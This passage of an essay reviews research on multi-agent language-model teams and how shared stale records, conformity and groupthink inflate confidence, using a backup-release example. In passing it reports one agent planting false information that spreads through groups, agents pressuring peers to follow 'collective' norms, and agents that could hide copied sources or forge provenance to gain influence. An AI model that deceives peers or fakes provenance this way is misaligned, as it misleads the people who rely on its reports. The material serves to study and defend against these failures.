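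The mathematical model underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong initial majority. Those recoveries happened when a hidden clue reached the shared evidence, which the model can't represent because it tracks only whether answers are right, not the facts behind them. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that a private answer is also an output of the language model and may not reveal what the agent "really" believes.

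### Facts that drop out of the discussion

An update can also disappear after everyone has heard it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a method called DelibTrace to track individual facts through three rounds of discussion in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no. After each round, another language model recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

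Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, about 22% to 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. GPT-4.1 agents lost the most. On the news stories, they lost 67.8% in full discussion but 19.2% when they wrote the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages, so most of the loss came from the exchange itself.

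An agent may have taken a fact into account without repeating it in the last round, and Wan and colleagues accept that some compression is necessary. But the facts that remained were more general than those that disappeared, and a model judged that the remaining facts gave a misleading picture of the original issue in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories.

For the release team, this could turn "restore failed at 09:12 on Wednesday" into "some concerns about backups". The shorter version is true, but it leaves out the time and the fact that somebody checked, the details that show why the newer report should override Monday's note. A manager who reads only the last round may see no reason to prefer it to that note.

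In one test, prompting agents to resist persuasion made their disagreements last longer but preserved hardly any more facts. Similarly, the fifth agent could keep voting against the release while its reason for doing so disappeared from the discussion.

### Trust in a lone dissenter

The fifth agent could be the one that is wrong, perhaps because it tested a server that the company retired last year, so these results don't necessarily mean that teams should listen more to whoever disagrees.

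Wan and colleagues tested a malicious version of this case. They gave one GPT-4.1 agent false information about a news story and gave the others true facts. The false information appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it saw the full story. Besides ignoring correct dissenters, teams can therefore accept false claims from a single agent.

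Anthropic found the same two-sided problem. Alongside the hidden profiles, it tested agents that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Agents needed to distrust the dissenting source in this test but listen to it in a hidden profile. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other.

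Such a change can have unpredictable effects. In HiddenBench, when Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to take an adversarial stance, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A general rule for whether to follow a lone dissenter can't work. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent disagrees in each of 100 releases, and that 30 of these dissenters have seen a real failure while 70 are mistaken. A team that always follows the majority goes ahead 30 times without a backup, while one that always follows the dissenter delays 70 releases for nothing. A rule in between only trades one kind of error for the other, unless something about the dissenting report shows whether the dissenter is right.

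Suppose the team asks each dissenter what it looked at and when. Of the 30 who are right, 27 can point to a direct check of the job after Monday, compared with 7 of the 70 who are mistaken. If the team stops only for dissenters who can point to such a check, it misses 3 real failures and delays 7 releases unnecessarily. That is 10 errors, compared with 30 if it ignores every dissenter and 70 if it stops for every one.

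The answers to those questions matter more than the number of agents on each side:

- "The note is two days old, and I don't trust it." The agent has a reasonable doubt but no new observation.
- "The job failed last Friday." This is a direct observation, but it is older than the note, and someone may have repaired the job since.
- "Another agent said it was broken." The team needs to find out what that agent saw.
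- "I ran a restore on the live server at 09:12 today, and it failed." This is a direct observation, and it is newer than the note.

The date has to be when the observation was made, not the date of the post or the file. Even a recent direct check can be wrong, as with the retired server, so the report should also name the system the agent tested. Asking the same questions also protects the team if the majority has the newer information. If the other four agents had each seen the job run successfully at ten o'clock, the report of the 09:12 failure would be the outdated one.

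A needless check of the backup job might delay the release by a few minutes, but going ahead without a backup could destroy customer data. The team should therefore be willing to check even when the dissenter is probably wrong.

### Separate facts and successive versions

Hidden profiles are an imperfect model of the release example because all their facts are true at the same time. Candidate A's eight good points don't contradict one another, so a group that lists every fact and adds them up gets the right answer. That method doesn't work for "the job works" and "the job failed", because the newer statement replaces the older one, however many agents repeat the older one. Some HiddenBench facts, such as that the dam is about to release water, resemble updates, but the bridge still exists and the agents only have to combine the two facts.

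This could make the release example easier to solve than a hidden profile. A single dated observation is enough to settle it, whereas a hidden profile may require facts from every member. The fifth agent also knows that its information contradicts the others', so it has a reason to speak up. In a hidden profile, members often don't realise that a fact is new to the rest of the group.

This case could also be harder than a hidden profile, where nobody has grounds to call another member's fact false. Here, the four agents with the note can point to a written record that contradicts the fifth. Full disclosure nearly eliminated errors on HiddenBench, but it might do much less here, because in the earlier experiment with obsolete statements, Qwen2.5-7B saw both versions and still gave the old answer more than half the time.

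None of these studies gave most of a team an old version of a fact and one member the new version. Such a test would need cases where the lone agent was wrong as well as cases where it was right. Otherwise, a team that believed every dissenter would get a perfect score.

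## Group polarisation and groupthink in people, compared with agents

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how groups grow surer of a view by discussing it, and researchers now apply two of their terms to language models. In group polarisation, discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Groupthink is Irving Janis's theory of how the wish for agreement in a close-knit group leads to bad decisions. The release agents look like a case of both, but five agents reading the same status note may have none of the things used to explain these effects in people: arguments that some members haven't heard, a reputation to protect, or loyalty to colleagues.

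### What counts as group polarisation

Suppose each member of a group takes a position on a scale where 0 is neutral. Let *x*<sub>before</sub> and *x*<sub>after</sub> be the average positions before and after discussion. The group has polarised if both averages are on the same side of 0 and

|*x*<sub>after</sub>| > |*x*<sub>before</sub>|.

For probabilities, the neutral point is 50%. If five release agents start at 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, their average is 76%. If they all end at 85%, the group has polarised, even though the agent that started at 90% has become less confident.

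A shift in the group's average is enough for group polarisation, but Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* requires the group to end up more extreme than any member was at the start. This happens in the original release example, where all five agents go from 80% to 95%. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) cites research on juries that often awarded punitive damages equal to or above the highest figure any juror had favoured beforehand.

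In politics, polarisation usually means that two camps move apart. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that deliberation reduced this kind of polarisation in an experiment with more than 500 registered American voters. The philosopher Robert Talisse calls group polarisation "belief polarization", according to Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda*. The two can occur together, since a liberal group and a conservative group that each become more extreme will end up further apart. The release agents are one group with one starting view, so they polarise without splitting into camps.

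### From the risky shift to the Colorado experiment

The first experiments were about risk. In 1961 James Stoner gave groups of management students descriptions of people choosing between a safe option and a risky one, such as keeping a secure job or taking a new one. The students stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. After discussion, groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had on average beforehand. Psychologists named this effect the risky shift.

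Stoner's students were all men training to be managers, who may not have wanted to look timid in front of one another. In 1962, Wallach, Kogan and Bem repeated the test with people for whom risk-taking mattered less. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* reports that these groups shifted toward risk too. Members kept the riskier view when they answered privately afterwards, and still held it two to six weeks later. People who answered again without a discussion didn't shift, so repetition alone didn't cause the change. Debate experiments with language models use a similar control when they ask agents to reconsider alone.

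Later groups sometimes became more cautious after discussion. Americans, for example, became more cautious about boarding a plane despite severe abdominal pain, and Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the questions that had made American groups bolder. Stoner's later thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts*, covers both directions. In Glaeser and Sunstein's summary of this research, the median member's position before the discussion best predicted the direction of the shift.

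Moscovici and Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to attitudes in 1969. French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also deepened.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people from Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, the conservatives became more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike. The sample was small, and the experiment can't show whether people became more wrong, because these questions have no agreed right answer.

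The same pattern appears in real court decisions. When all the judges on an American appeals panel were appointed by presidents of the same party, Republican appointees vote more conservatively and Democratic appointees vote more liberally. Glaeser and Sunstein report that researchers have found this in more than twenty areas of law.

### Three explanations, and what they imply for one shared note

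Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that each member of a group knows only some of the arguments, and that new arguments change minds. If the group leans one way, most of the arguments its members know will favour that side, so discussion gives each member more new arguments for it than against it.

Agents that have read only Monday's note have almost nothing new to tell one another, so the theory predicts little or no shift when each agent posts that the backup is fine. They can still think of different arguments from the same text. One might point out that the engineer is experienced, and another that backup jobs rarely break within two days. These arguments could move an agent that hadn't thought of them, even though no agent has made a new observation. Five copies of one model will probably think of similar arguments, which makes a shift even less likely.

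Social comparison theory assumes that people care how they look to themselves and others. Someone who thinks of herself as fairly bold may move further towards risk to keep that self-image if she learns that her colleagues are just as bold. She needs to know only their positions, not their arguments. This explanation applies to agents only if something acts like a wish to compare well with others. An instruction to be decisive might have a similar effect, but an agent whose only task is to estimate the chance that a working backup exists has no reason to outdo its colleagues.

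A third explanation is corroboration. People who are unsure of a view tend to state it moderately, then become more confident and state it more strongly when they hear that others share it. This requires neither a new argument nor an interest in reputation, so it is the only one of the three explanations that directly predicts a rise from 80% to 95% after four short posts of agreement. Matching posts can justify a small rise by removing doubt about the note's wording, but they can't justify a rise to 95%.

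The human evidence supports more than one explanation of group polarisation. In experiments, groups shifted both when members saw one another's initial answers without discussion and when they discussed the problem without exchanging those answers. Isenberg's 1986 review found support for both persuasive arguments and social comparison, with larger effects for persuasive arguments. The release agents are an unusual case because a shared record removes most of what the persuasive-arguments explanation depends on.

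### A model of people who treat opinions as independent

Polarisation can be entirely rational. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, people estimate an unknown quantity *D*, which has an average of 0. Each person receives a signal equal to *D* plus a random error. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the precision of what people know beforehand and *P*<sub>1</sub> the precision of one signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Someone who receives a signal *S* should estimate *D* as

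*P*<sub>1</sub>*S* / (*P*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose *P*<sub>0</sub> is 4, *P*<sub>1</sub> is 1, and three people receive the signals 0, 1 and 2. Alone, the person with the highest signal estimates 0.4. If the errors are independent and all three share their signals, the right estimate is 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than anyone's initial estimate. The group has good reason to move away from 0 because sharing the signals gave it more evidence.

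The problem begins when people share a source. Let *ν* be the fraction of each signal's error variance that everyone has in common. Rearranged slightly, the right estimate for *n* people whose signals average *S* is

*n*<sub>eff</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>*S* / (*P*<sub>0</sub> + *n*<sub>eff</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>), with *n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ν*).

This is the effective number of independent votes again, with the common share of the error in place of the correlation. Glaeser and Sunstein's "Credulous Bayesians" use the correct formula but take the common share to be *λν* instead of *ν*, where *λ* is 1 for people who allow fully for their common source and 0 for people who ignore it.

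For example, suppose the release agents want to know how far the backup's size is from normal. Before reading anything, they expect a difference of 0 gigabytes, with a variance of 1. According to the note, the backup is 1 gigabyte too large, and the note's error variance is also 1. Every agent copies the same figure, so *ν* is 1. The table shows what happens if they ignore the copying and set *λ* to 0.

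| Agents reading the note | Their estimate | Error variance they believe in | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Agents that allowed for the common source would have the top row's values at every group size. Agents that don't allow for it become less accurate and more confident as the group grows, because they move closer to taking the note's figure at face value. Five agents that allow for half of the common error would do much better, with an actual error variance of 0.53 and a believed variance of 0.38.

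A second source helps credulous readers more than careful ones. Suppose four agents all read one note. The error variance is 0.50 for careful agents and 0.68 for credulous agents, which don't account for their common source. If two of the four instead read another note with an independent error, the variances fall to 0.33 and 0.36. Glaeser and Sunstein prove a general version of this result and use it to argue for intellectual diversity in courts and regulatory agencies.

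The model is the closest human parallel to the release agents because it explains both the more extreme views and the unearned confidence without assuming any desire to conform. People make the same error in the correlation-neglect experiments. But the model doesn't include the passage of time, so it can represent Tuesday's change only as one more error that all the readers share. The Colorado evidence is also indirect, because nobody measured how much each person learned from the discussion. Glaeser and Sunstein think those participants had little new to tell one another, since they had heard the same public debates for years.

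### Confidence in human groups

Heath and Gonzalez found in 1995 that people who discussed a decision with others before making it became more confident but did not choose better. They suggested that explaining a choice to someone else leads people to build a more coherent case for it. An agent that writes a paragraph defending the note might do the same, even if nobody replies.

In a 2011 study, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland, and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. Anyone who took the agreement between answers as a sign of reliability would also have become too confident, like the release manager reading the message board.

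The evidence that discussion raises stated confidence is weaker for agents than for people. Bertalanič and Fortuna found almost no difference in confidence between agents that debated and agents that worked alone, though many were nearly 100% confident from the start.

### Janis's theory of groupthink and its critics

Janis developed his theory in the 1970s from studies of American foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. His first condition for groupthink was a cohesive group, whose members value belonging to it. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* says cohesiveness may lead members to "agree at all costs". Janis also identified faults in how the group works, such as isolation from outside advice, a leader who pushes a preferred option, members with similar backgrounds, and no orderly way to compare alternatives. A stressful situation, perhaps after a recent failure,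 also makes groupthink more likely.

He listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- belief in the group's own morality
- shared rationalisation of warnings
- stereotyped views of opponents
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- direct pressure on dissenters
- "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information

In Janis's account, these symptoms lead to a poor search for information, little attention to risks and no backup plan.

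Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that the full groupthink theory had little support. Much of the evidence came from case studies of decisions that had already turned out badly, which makes it easy to find warning signs in hindsight. A proper test would also look for the same symptoms in groups that decided well. Experiments have tested only parts of the theory, and results for cohesion, its central condition, have been mixed. The part about leaders has better support. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites laboratory tests in which groups with directive leaders considered fewer alternatives and facts.

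The release agents show at least one apparent symptom of groupthink, since five posts that repeat one note create an illusion of unanimous independent support. But the symptom doesn't establish Janis's cause, the desire for agreement, because the same five posts would appear if every agent honestly reported what it had read and none cared about agreeing.

### How rational agents can stay wrong together

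A group can stay wrong even when its members reason perfectly. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models agents that repeatedly choose an action. In each round, every agent receives a new private signal about the true state, chooses the action that looks best, and then sees the others' choices but never their signals. The agents update by Bayes' rule and gain nothing from matching one another.

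A small example shows why they can get stuck. Suppose five agents start at even odds on whether the backup works, and each private signal is right 70% of the time. The backup is broken, but by chance all five first signals indicate that it works, so all five agents choose "works". Each agent can infer the others' first signals from their choices. Together, the five signals give odds of (7/3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 69 to 1, that the backup works.

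Now suppose that every agent gets four correct signals, each indicating that the backup is broken. An agent's own signals are then one for "works" and four for "broken", which alone would put the chance of a working backup at about 7%. But the agent also counts the four colleagues who initially chose "works". That leaves a net lead of one signal for "works", or a 70% chance, so the agent sticks with its choice.

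Its colleagues do the same for the same reason. The agents learn nothing from one another's unchanged choices during these rounds, because none of them could yet have received enough bad signals to switch. If the five pooled their signals, they would have 20 for "broken" and 5 for "works", and the chance that the backup works would be about three in a million.

This example needs an unlikely run of signals, but Harel and colleagues show that this kind of wrong agreement severely slows learning in large groups. When signals are normally distributed, a group of any size whose members see only one another's actions eventually learns more slowly than four agents that share their signals. In a group of 100, actions therefore transmit at most 4% of the private information in the long run.

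The agents in this model eventually recover because private signals keep arriving until one of them switches. The release agents get no such correction unless one of them checks the backup job.

### Tests for groupthink among language models

*GILCID* is a framework for testing groupthink among language-model agents. It draws on Janis's theory and on experiments with people, and uses five numerical measures for three related phenomena: group polarisation, pressure for conformity and the spiral of silence. The spiral of silence is a theory that people with minority views keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger.

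Bai and colleagues report that groups of agents systematically shifted their decisions and the positions they expressed, which they describe as human-like groupthink. They also analyse the effects of task type, group size and authority, and report that labels giving agents authority increased groupthink. They propose two ways to reduce groupthink without retraining the models.

These measures quantify behaviour that other accounts only describe. They correspond to some of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, mainly self-censorship and pressure on dissenters. Group polarisation wasn't on his list. A shift in an agent's expressed position doesn't reveal its cause. The agent may have met a better argument, treated the majority as evidence, or followed an instruction to cooperate. To find self-censorship, researchers need to compare what an agent posts with what it answers privately, as Mansuri and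 colleagues did. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how often an agent criticises a claim alone and in a group. They also caution that conformity in tests may differ from conformity in systems with real stakes and competing goals.

*Consistent but Biased* tests the leader's role more directly. Seven agents acted as a spine surgery department and discussed 20 published cases of pressure on the spinal cord in the neck. One agent chaired the discussion and made the final decision. The researchers generated the medical evidence once and replayed it word for word, changing only the instructions to the chair and its deputy.

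A chair without a special persona chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. A chair told to be autocratic did so in 93%, and one told to avoid responsibility did so in 2%. Surgery was still the eventual plan in nearly all decisions, so the chair mostly affected when it would happen.

Decisions were also more consistent under the autocratic and avoidant chairs, but the extra agreement came from the chair's bias. Three runs of the same case agreed completely in 85% to 90% of cases with either persona, compared with 50% without one. A chair that chose to operate in 93% of runs, whatever the case, would make that choice three times in a row 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.31 without a persona and no higher with either persona.

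Some of these behaviours followed from explicit rules. When Bai and colleagues described only the autocratic chair's personality, such as its need to be right, the chair still decided quickly. The psychology of directive leaders predicts that it would also ignore warning signs and drop its fallback plans, but it did neither. Because the speaking order was fixed, the experiment couldn't test whether junior agents would fall silent.

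### Groups of people and agents on the same task

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) matched agents with 100 human groups that had discussed the card puzzle used by Tak and colleagues. Each agent started with the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. All agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

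About a fifth of the people never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the agents. Depending on how the researcher treated these silent members, between 24% and 57% of human groups ended in full agreement. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. The table shows the percentage of groups in which all members gave the same final answer.

| Groups | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
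|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| All 100 groups, messages visible | 24–57 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| All 100 groups, messages hidden | – | 31.0 | 91.0 |

The bottom row separates two causes of agreement. In chat mode, hiding the other agents' messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement depended on seeing them. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without seeing any messages. The agents had started from different people's answers, but most reached the same answer independently because they were the same model solving the same puzzle.

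Shao reworded the puzzle with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not rely on a well-known solution. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. These results come mainly from one model and one puzzle, though groups of agents using another model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did.

### Which human causes carry over to agents

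**Common information** affects agents as well as people, and it can be a more extreme problem for agents. The people in the Colorado experiment had heard roughly the same public debates, while the five release agents read the same sentence. An error in that sentence can reach all five without involving any feature of human psychology.

**Observed agreement** also influences both people and agents. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people matched the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer, and 70% went along with the group at least once in twelve trials. Agreement among agents fell when Shao hid the messages, which shows that some agents also respond to what their peers write. Tak and colleagues found that a simple formula based on an agent's initial answer and its peers' answers explained how agents changed their answers better than it explained how people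 did. But following others doesn't always lead agents to the human pattern of group polarisation, in which an existing preference gets stronger. Flint and colleagues found that interaction between agents can sometimes reverse a preference.

**Cohesion**, by which Janis meant that members value belonging to the group, is more doubtful in agents. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents conformed more to a wrong consensus when it came from their own group and less when it came from another. The paper also describes agents in a recent deployment that called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressured one another to follow group norms. So a group label can change what agents do, much as it does with people. But this doesn't show that agents value belonging, since they may have learned from human writing how group members usually talk.

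**Reputation** raises a similar problem. Glaeser and Sunstein model people whose statements mix what they know with what their group expects to hear. Listeners who take those statements literally become biased, and the bias grows with group size. An agent has no career to protect, but if its training makes it agreeable, its posts can mix the two and mislead readers in the same way. Agents also respond to others' apparent standing. Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found that appeals to credibility could sway an agent's judgement in some contexts.

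A minority may fall silent without being afraid. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) examines whether majority opinions can crowd out minority ones among language models, where the usual explanation, fear of isolation, doesn't directly apply. It varies whether agents have a history of earlier opinions and an assigned persona. Bai and colleagues report from research on silence in such groups that it depends on a discussion history, and that a persona alone doesn't produce it. The release team might therefore hear more disagreement by deleting old posts before asking an agent for its opinion than by assuring it that nobody will blame it for disagreeing.

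Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers learned in training. People have no real equivalent, even when they share an education and an employer. Shao's reasoning agents agreed almost as often without messages as with them, so a release manager who stopped five copies of one model from exchanging messages could still get the same mistake from all five.

**Copied context** is also unique to agents. People who heard on Monday that the backup works will remember it differently by Wednesday, whereas agents can all start Wednesday with exactly the same text, including any conclusion that an earlier agent drew from the note. They may then agree before exchanging any messages, with no dissent to suppress.

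## What counts as independent confirmation and how to obtain it

An observation independently confirms a record if it could have come out differently had the record been stale. If the result would have been the same either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the record is still true don't change. If several agents all start from a note written on Monday, and a failure on Tuesday makes it outdated, they can find this out only by checking something the failure would have changed.

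To apply this definition, suppose the job did break on Tuesday, and ask what each source would have reported on Wednesday.

| Source | Report if the job broke on Tuesday | Independent confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent rereads the note | "Backup job working" | No |
| A different model reads the note | "Backup job working" | No |
| An agent reads a summary of the note | "Backup job working" | No |
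| An agent runs the backup again | Probably an error | Yes |

A second reading or a different model can correct a misreading of the note, but neither can reveal what happened on Tuesday.

Even a separate source isn't always enough. Suppose a second engineer also checked the job on Monday, without talking to the first. Her report makes it less likely that the first engineer looked at the wrong server, so the note was more likely to be true when written. But her report doesn't show whether the job has broken since, because she would have seen the same thing on Monday either way.

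A new run does not always provide independent confirmation. Some scripts report success whenever they reach the last line, and some dashboards display the last saved status. An agent that relies on either to check a backup would see the same result even if the backup were broken.

### The value of one direct check

Suppose a test of the backup passes 90% of the time when the backup works and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The release manager has read the note and is at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. A pass multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9:

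- After a pass, 7/3 × 9 = 21, a probability of about 95%.
- After a failure, 7/3 × 1/9 ≈ 0.26, a probability of about 21%.

Reading the note ten more times would leave her confidence at 70%. A second passing result from the test would raise it to 99.5% if the test's errors were independent between runs, but they may not be. If the test only checks whether a backup file exists, it will pass every time even if the file is corrupt.

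She shouldn't expect the test to make her more confident. It has a 66% chance of passing and a 34% chance of failing, and her average confidence after the test, weighted by those chances, is still 70%. The test is valuable because it can change what she does. Suppose she loses 100 units by releasing without a working backup and 10 by delaying. At 70%, releasing has an expected loss of 30, so without a test she should delay and lose 10. With the test, she releases after a pass and delays after a failure, for an expected loss of 6.4. The test is therefore worth running if she loses less than 3.6 units by running it.

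Suppose she has counted five posts as five checks and is 98.6% confident. The expected loss from releasing then seems to be only 1.4 units, and the test seems to reduce it by about 0.17. The test would actually reduce it by 23.6, because without it she would release at a true expected loss of 30. Confidence inflation can therefore remove the reason to run the check that would correct it.

### Keeping the record current

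The easiest remedy for staleness is to record the time of each observation. "Backup job ran without errors, Monday 02:00" is only slightly longer than "Backup job working", and it lets a reader work out how old the note is. This helps only if writers include the time, every later summary keeps it, and readers take it into account. Models do so unreliably when they are the readers. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) evaluated 18 models on conversations with time gaps between messages. The models often failed to account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool, and relied too much or too little on earlier information.

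Software can enforce an expiry date on a note instead of leaving the agent to decide whether the note is too old. If backup jobs break once every twenty days on average, the probability that an initially correct note about them is still correct falls below 90% after 20 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 2.1 days. A team that requires 90% would set the note to expire after two days.

Usually nobody knows how quickly a fact will go out of date. Chao and colleagues had to estimate this when they built STALE, so they asked a language model for the latest date on which each fact would plausibly still hold. They told the model to use a stated duration such as "for 6 weeks" if there was one, common sense for temporary conditions, and a date far in the future for lasting changes such as a move to another city. The fact that a backup job is working doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. An expiry date also misses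 changes that happen before it, and shortening the period to catch more of them requires more checks.

#### Replacing old entries

A shared store can also replace an old entry when a newer one contradicts it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this on MemClaw, a live memory service that some of them built. Each entry records its writer, its status, and links to any entry it replaces.

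The researchers wrote two conflicting values for each of 100 facts, such as the region a service runs in. They did this once in sequence and once simultaneously, making 200 pairs. Other tests measured whether agents could find new entries and trace old ones.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chains of four linked entries traced to their origin, with the right writers | 50 of 50 |
| Searches by teammates that found a new entry within 30 seconds | 117 of 120 |
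| Old value replaced, when the service had accepted both values | 90 of 90 |
| Old value replaced, all pairs | 98 of 200 |
| Searches that returned two values as current | 0 of 200 |

The replacement step worked whenever it had both values to compare, but it often didn't have both because a duplicate filter runs first and rejected 206 of the 400 writes. "The job is working" and "the job is broken" are nearly the same text, so a filter like this can mistake a correction for a copy. Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions before filtering duplicates, or loosening the filter for entries that state a fact in structured form. Some of the rejections came from repetitive wording in their test data, so ordinary use could produce fewer.

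The last row of the table can miss stale reads because the test counts one only when a search returns more than one current value. If the filter rejects the correction, the search returns only the old value, and the test records no problem.

The service also takes a median of 1.8 seconds to process each write, and more than 19 seconds for the slowest 1%. The researchers tested their own service on a single account and didn't compare it with anything else. The perfect tracing score shows that the store keeps the links it receives, but the test program supplied those links, and a working agent might leave them out.

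Replacing the note would still leave "backups covered" in the release plan. *PACMI* (2026) proposes following provenance links to invalidate the memories that depend on an outdated one. Its scoring allows an agent to use an old memory as history, so "the job worked on Monday" remains usable as long as nobody presents it as current. CUPMEM addresses the same problem without links by searching related areas of memory when new information arrives. Both methods need somebody to report the change, so neither would have helped with Tuesday's failure, which nobody reported.

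#### Checking before a costly action

A new check immediately before the release doesn't depend on anyone having reported anything. A thorough check, such as restoring all the data to a spare server, may take hours, so teams can't check every record this way. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) is about verification failures when agents inherit memory and have a limited budget for checking it. Judging by the calculation for the release manager, that budget is best used where a mistake would do serious harm and a result could change the decision.

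The result of a check can go out of date as soon as the check ends. In the canary case, a reading went out of date in under four seconds, so an agent that tests the backup in the morning and releases in the evening has left hours in which the backup could have changed.

### One vote per source

The five matching posts need a different remedy, which is to count the observations behind them. Bara gives this idea an exact form. Let Θ be the fact in question, *R* the reports a reader has already counted, and *Z* a new report. The new report adds nothing if

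*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning *Z* would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. Bara calls a report that satisfies the equation an epistemic Sybil. A method for combining reports is resistant to epistemic Sybils if adding one never changes its answer.

Two results follow. One is a limit on what processing can achieve. If agents derive reports *Y* from evidence *E* and nothing else, then

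*I*(Θ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(Θ; *E*),

so no number of summaries, translations or critiques of Monday's note can contain more information about the backup than the note does. They can contain less, and a second report may bring out something that the first left in the source.

The other result is that a method that uses only the reports can't both ignore copies and give independent reports their proper weight, as with the two matching reports in the earlier example. A better prompt or text classifier can improve the odds of guessing whether reports are copied or independent, but can't guarantee the right answer.

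To weigh the reports better, a reader needs to know where each one came from. A list of original sources shows which reports share a source. A full record of how each report was derived can show that it came only from reports already counted. To calculate exact weights, the reader also needs to know how strongly reports from the same source depend on one another.

#### Counting roots on a message board

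*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) counts "evidence roots". Exactly one report introduces each root, and later reports that use it must link back to a report that has it. An agent that only passes on a claim adds no root.

Suppose two agents post that they have read Monday's note, a third repeats their posts, and a fourth reads the note and also runs the backup on Wednesday. The four posts rest on only two independent checks, the engineer's on Monday and the fourth agent's on Wednesday. If five different models only read the note, their posts would all still rest on the engineer's check.

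*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which two claims are independent only if each has at least one recognised root and they share none. This sensibly prevents a claim with no known origin from corroborating anything. But if the rule were applied to whole posts, the fourth agent's post would not count as independent of the others either, because it draws partly on the note. The agent can avoid this by entering the backup run as a separate record.

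Giving each root one vote discards information when several reports from the same root add something. For example, if agents sometimes misread the note, a second reading can catch the mistake.

Giving each source one vote also doesn't account for the age of observations. If Monday's run works and Wednesday's fails, the vote is tied. The team still has to let the newer observation replace the older one.

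#### Missing or false provenance

Provenance is reliable only if each agent passes it on accurately. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out five checks on each agent's output: it is in a readable format that includes the claim, the claim's support status is unchanged, the source is unchanged, the evidence is unchanged, and the history of who handled the claim is correct. The measure covers one step at a time, so if every agent passed 95% of the time, independently of the others, a claim would get through four agents intact only 81% of the time.

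Those checks compare an output with what the agent received, so an agent can pass them all while preserving a false source. If independent reports get more weight, an agent that wants influence also has a reason to hide what it copied. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore add a claimed origin that gives it more weight.

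Even true and complete records can fail to reveal a shared source of error. Bara points out that two datasets can sample the same population, and two sensors can suffer the same interference. If two agents ran separate tests of the backup through the same faulty network connection, their records would show two roots even though the fault could affect both results.

### Recording answers before discussion

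A team can limit how much agents influence one another by having each agent record its answer, its evidence and when it made the observation before it sees anyone else's answer. The manager then has the original answers even if all the agents later agree. Separate sessions aren't enough if the agents share a file of earlier endorsements, so the software has to hide the endorsements too. Removing the names attached to each fact, which helped in most of the CrossProfile tests, serves a similar purpose.

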